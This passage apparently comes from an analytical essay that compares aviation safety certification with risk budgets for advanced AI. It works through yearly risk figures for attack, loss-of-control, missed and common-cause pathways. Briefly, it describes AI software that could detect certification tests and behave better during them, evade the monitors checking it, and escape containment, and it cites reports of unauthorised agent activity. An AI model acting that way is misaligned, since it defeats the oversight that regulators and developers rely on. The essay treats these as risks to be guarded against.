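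Suppose that cyberattacks also carry a risk of 2 × 10^-3 without safeguards and 2 × 10^-4 with them, and that the risk from loss of control equals its full share of the limit. The total is then 7 × 10^-4, which is within the limit. Two kinds of mistake could make this result wrong.

The regulator might have missed a pathway. For example, hundreds of power companies might follow the same model's advice, and a single error in that advice could black out several countries without an attack or any loss of control of the model. The reserve helps only if the missing risk is small. If this pathway adds 2 × 10^-3 per year, the true total is nearly three times the limit, although every calculation in the file is correct. Making the three known pathways ten times safer would only bring the total down to about 2.1 × 10^-3.

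Alternatively, two pathways might share a cause. The biological and cyber safeguards both depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and neither works on a stolen copy. Suppose thieves have such a copy in one year out of five. The yearly risk for each of the two pathways becomes

0.8 × (2 × 10^-4) + 0.2 × (2 × 10^-3) = 5.6 × 10^-4.

| Case | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Missed pathway | Total per year | Within 10^-3? |
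|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-4 | None | 7 × 10^-4 | Yes |
| One pathway missed | 2 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-3 | 2.7 × 10^-3 | No |
| Theft disables two sets of safeguards | 5.6 × 10^-4 | 5.6 × 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-4 | None | 1.42 × 10^-3 | No |

Adding up the risks from each pathway is still safe when the pathways share a cause, as it was for Concorde's failure conditions. The mistake is in the separate estimates, which both left out theft. A regulator could easily get this result by having a different team assess each pathway, since each team might assume that another was handling security. Aviation engineers look for common causes as a separate task, and a combined scheme for AI would need to include the same task.

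### Attackers and catastrophes

Aviation's numerical limits apply to failures whose rates someone can estimate and manage, which excludes deliberate attacks. Making one hydraulic pump more reliable doesn't make the others fail more often, but attackers respond to safeguards. If strong biological safeguards persuaded some groups to try cyberattacks instead, and the number of those attempts rose by half, the cyberattack risk in the worked example would rise from 2 × 10^-4 to 3 × 10^-4, using up its entire share without any change in the model.

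Aviation offers just as little guidance on software that can work against its own safeguards. A flight-control program cannot recognise a certification test and behave better during it, or look for a way around the monitor that checks its commands. DO-178's methods assume that a program may contain errors but will not try to evade its safeguards. They may still help a developer build its containment systems correctly, and the misconfigured tests of 2026 suggest that this is worthwhile.

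Aviation has also learned from its accidents, and Downer attributes most of its reliability to this. AI developers can learn from incidents too, at least for some dangers. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each case may reveal a weakness in monitoring or containment before a more capable model exploits it, if small and large escapes have similar causes.

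There might be no small engineered pandemic to learn from. The people running a safety system for AI can't wait for a second catastrophe to show which assumption was wrong, as aviation did with the 737 MAX. They would have to find mistakes through tests, near misses and outside criticism alone, while aviation has always had accidents to learn from as well.
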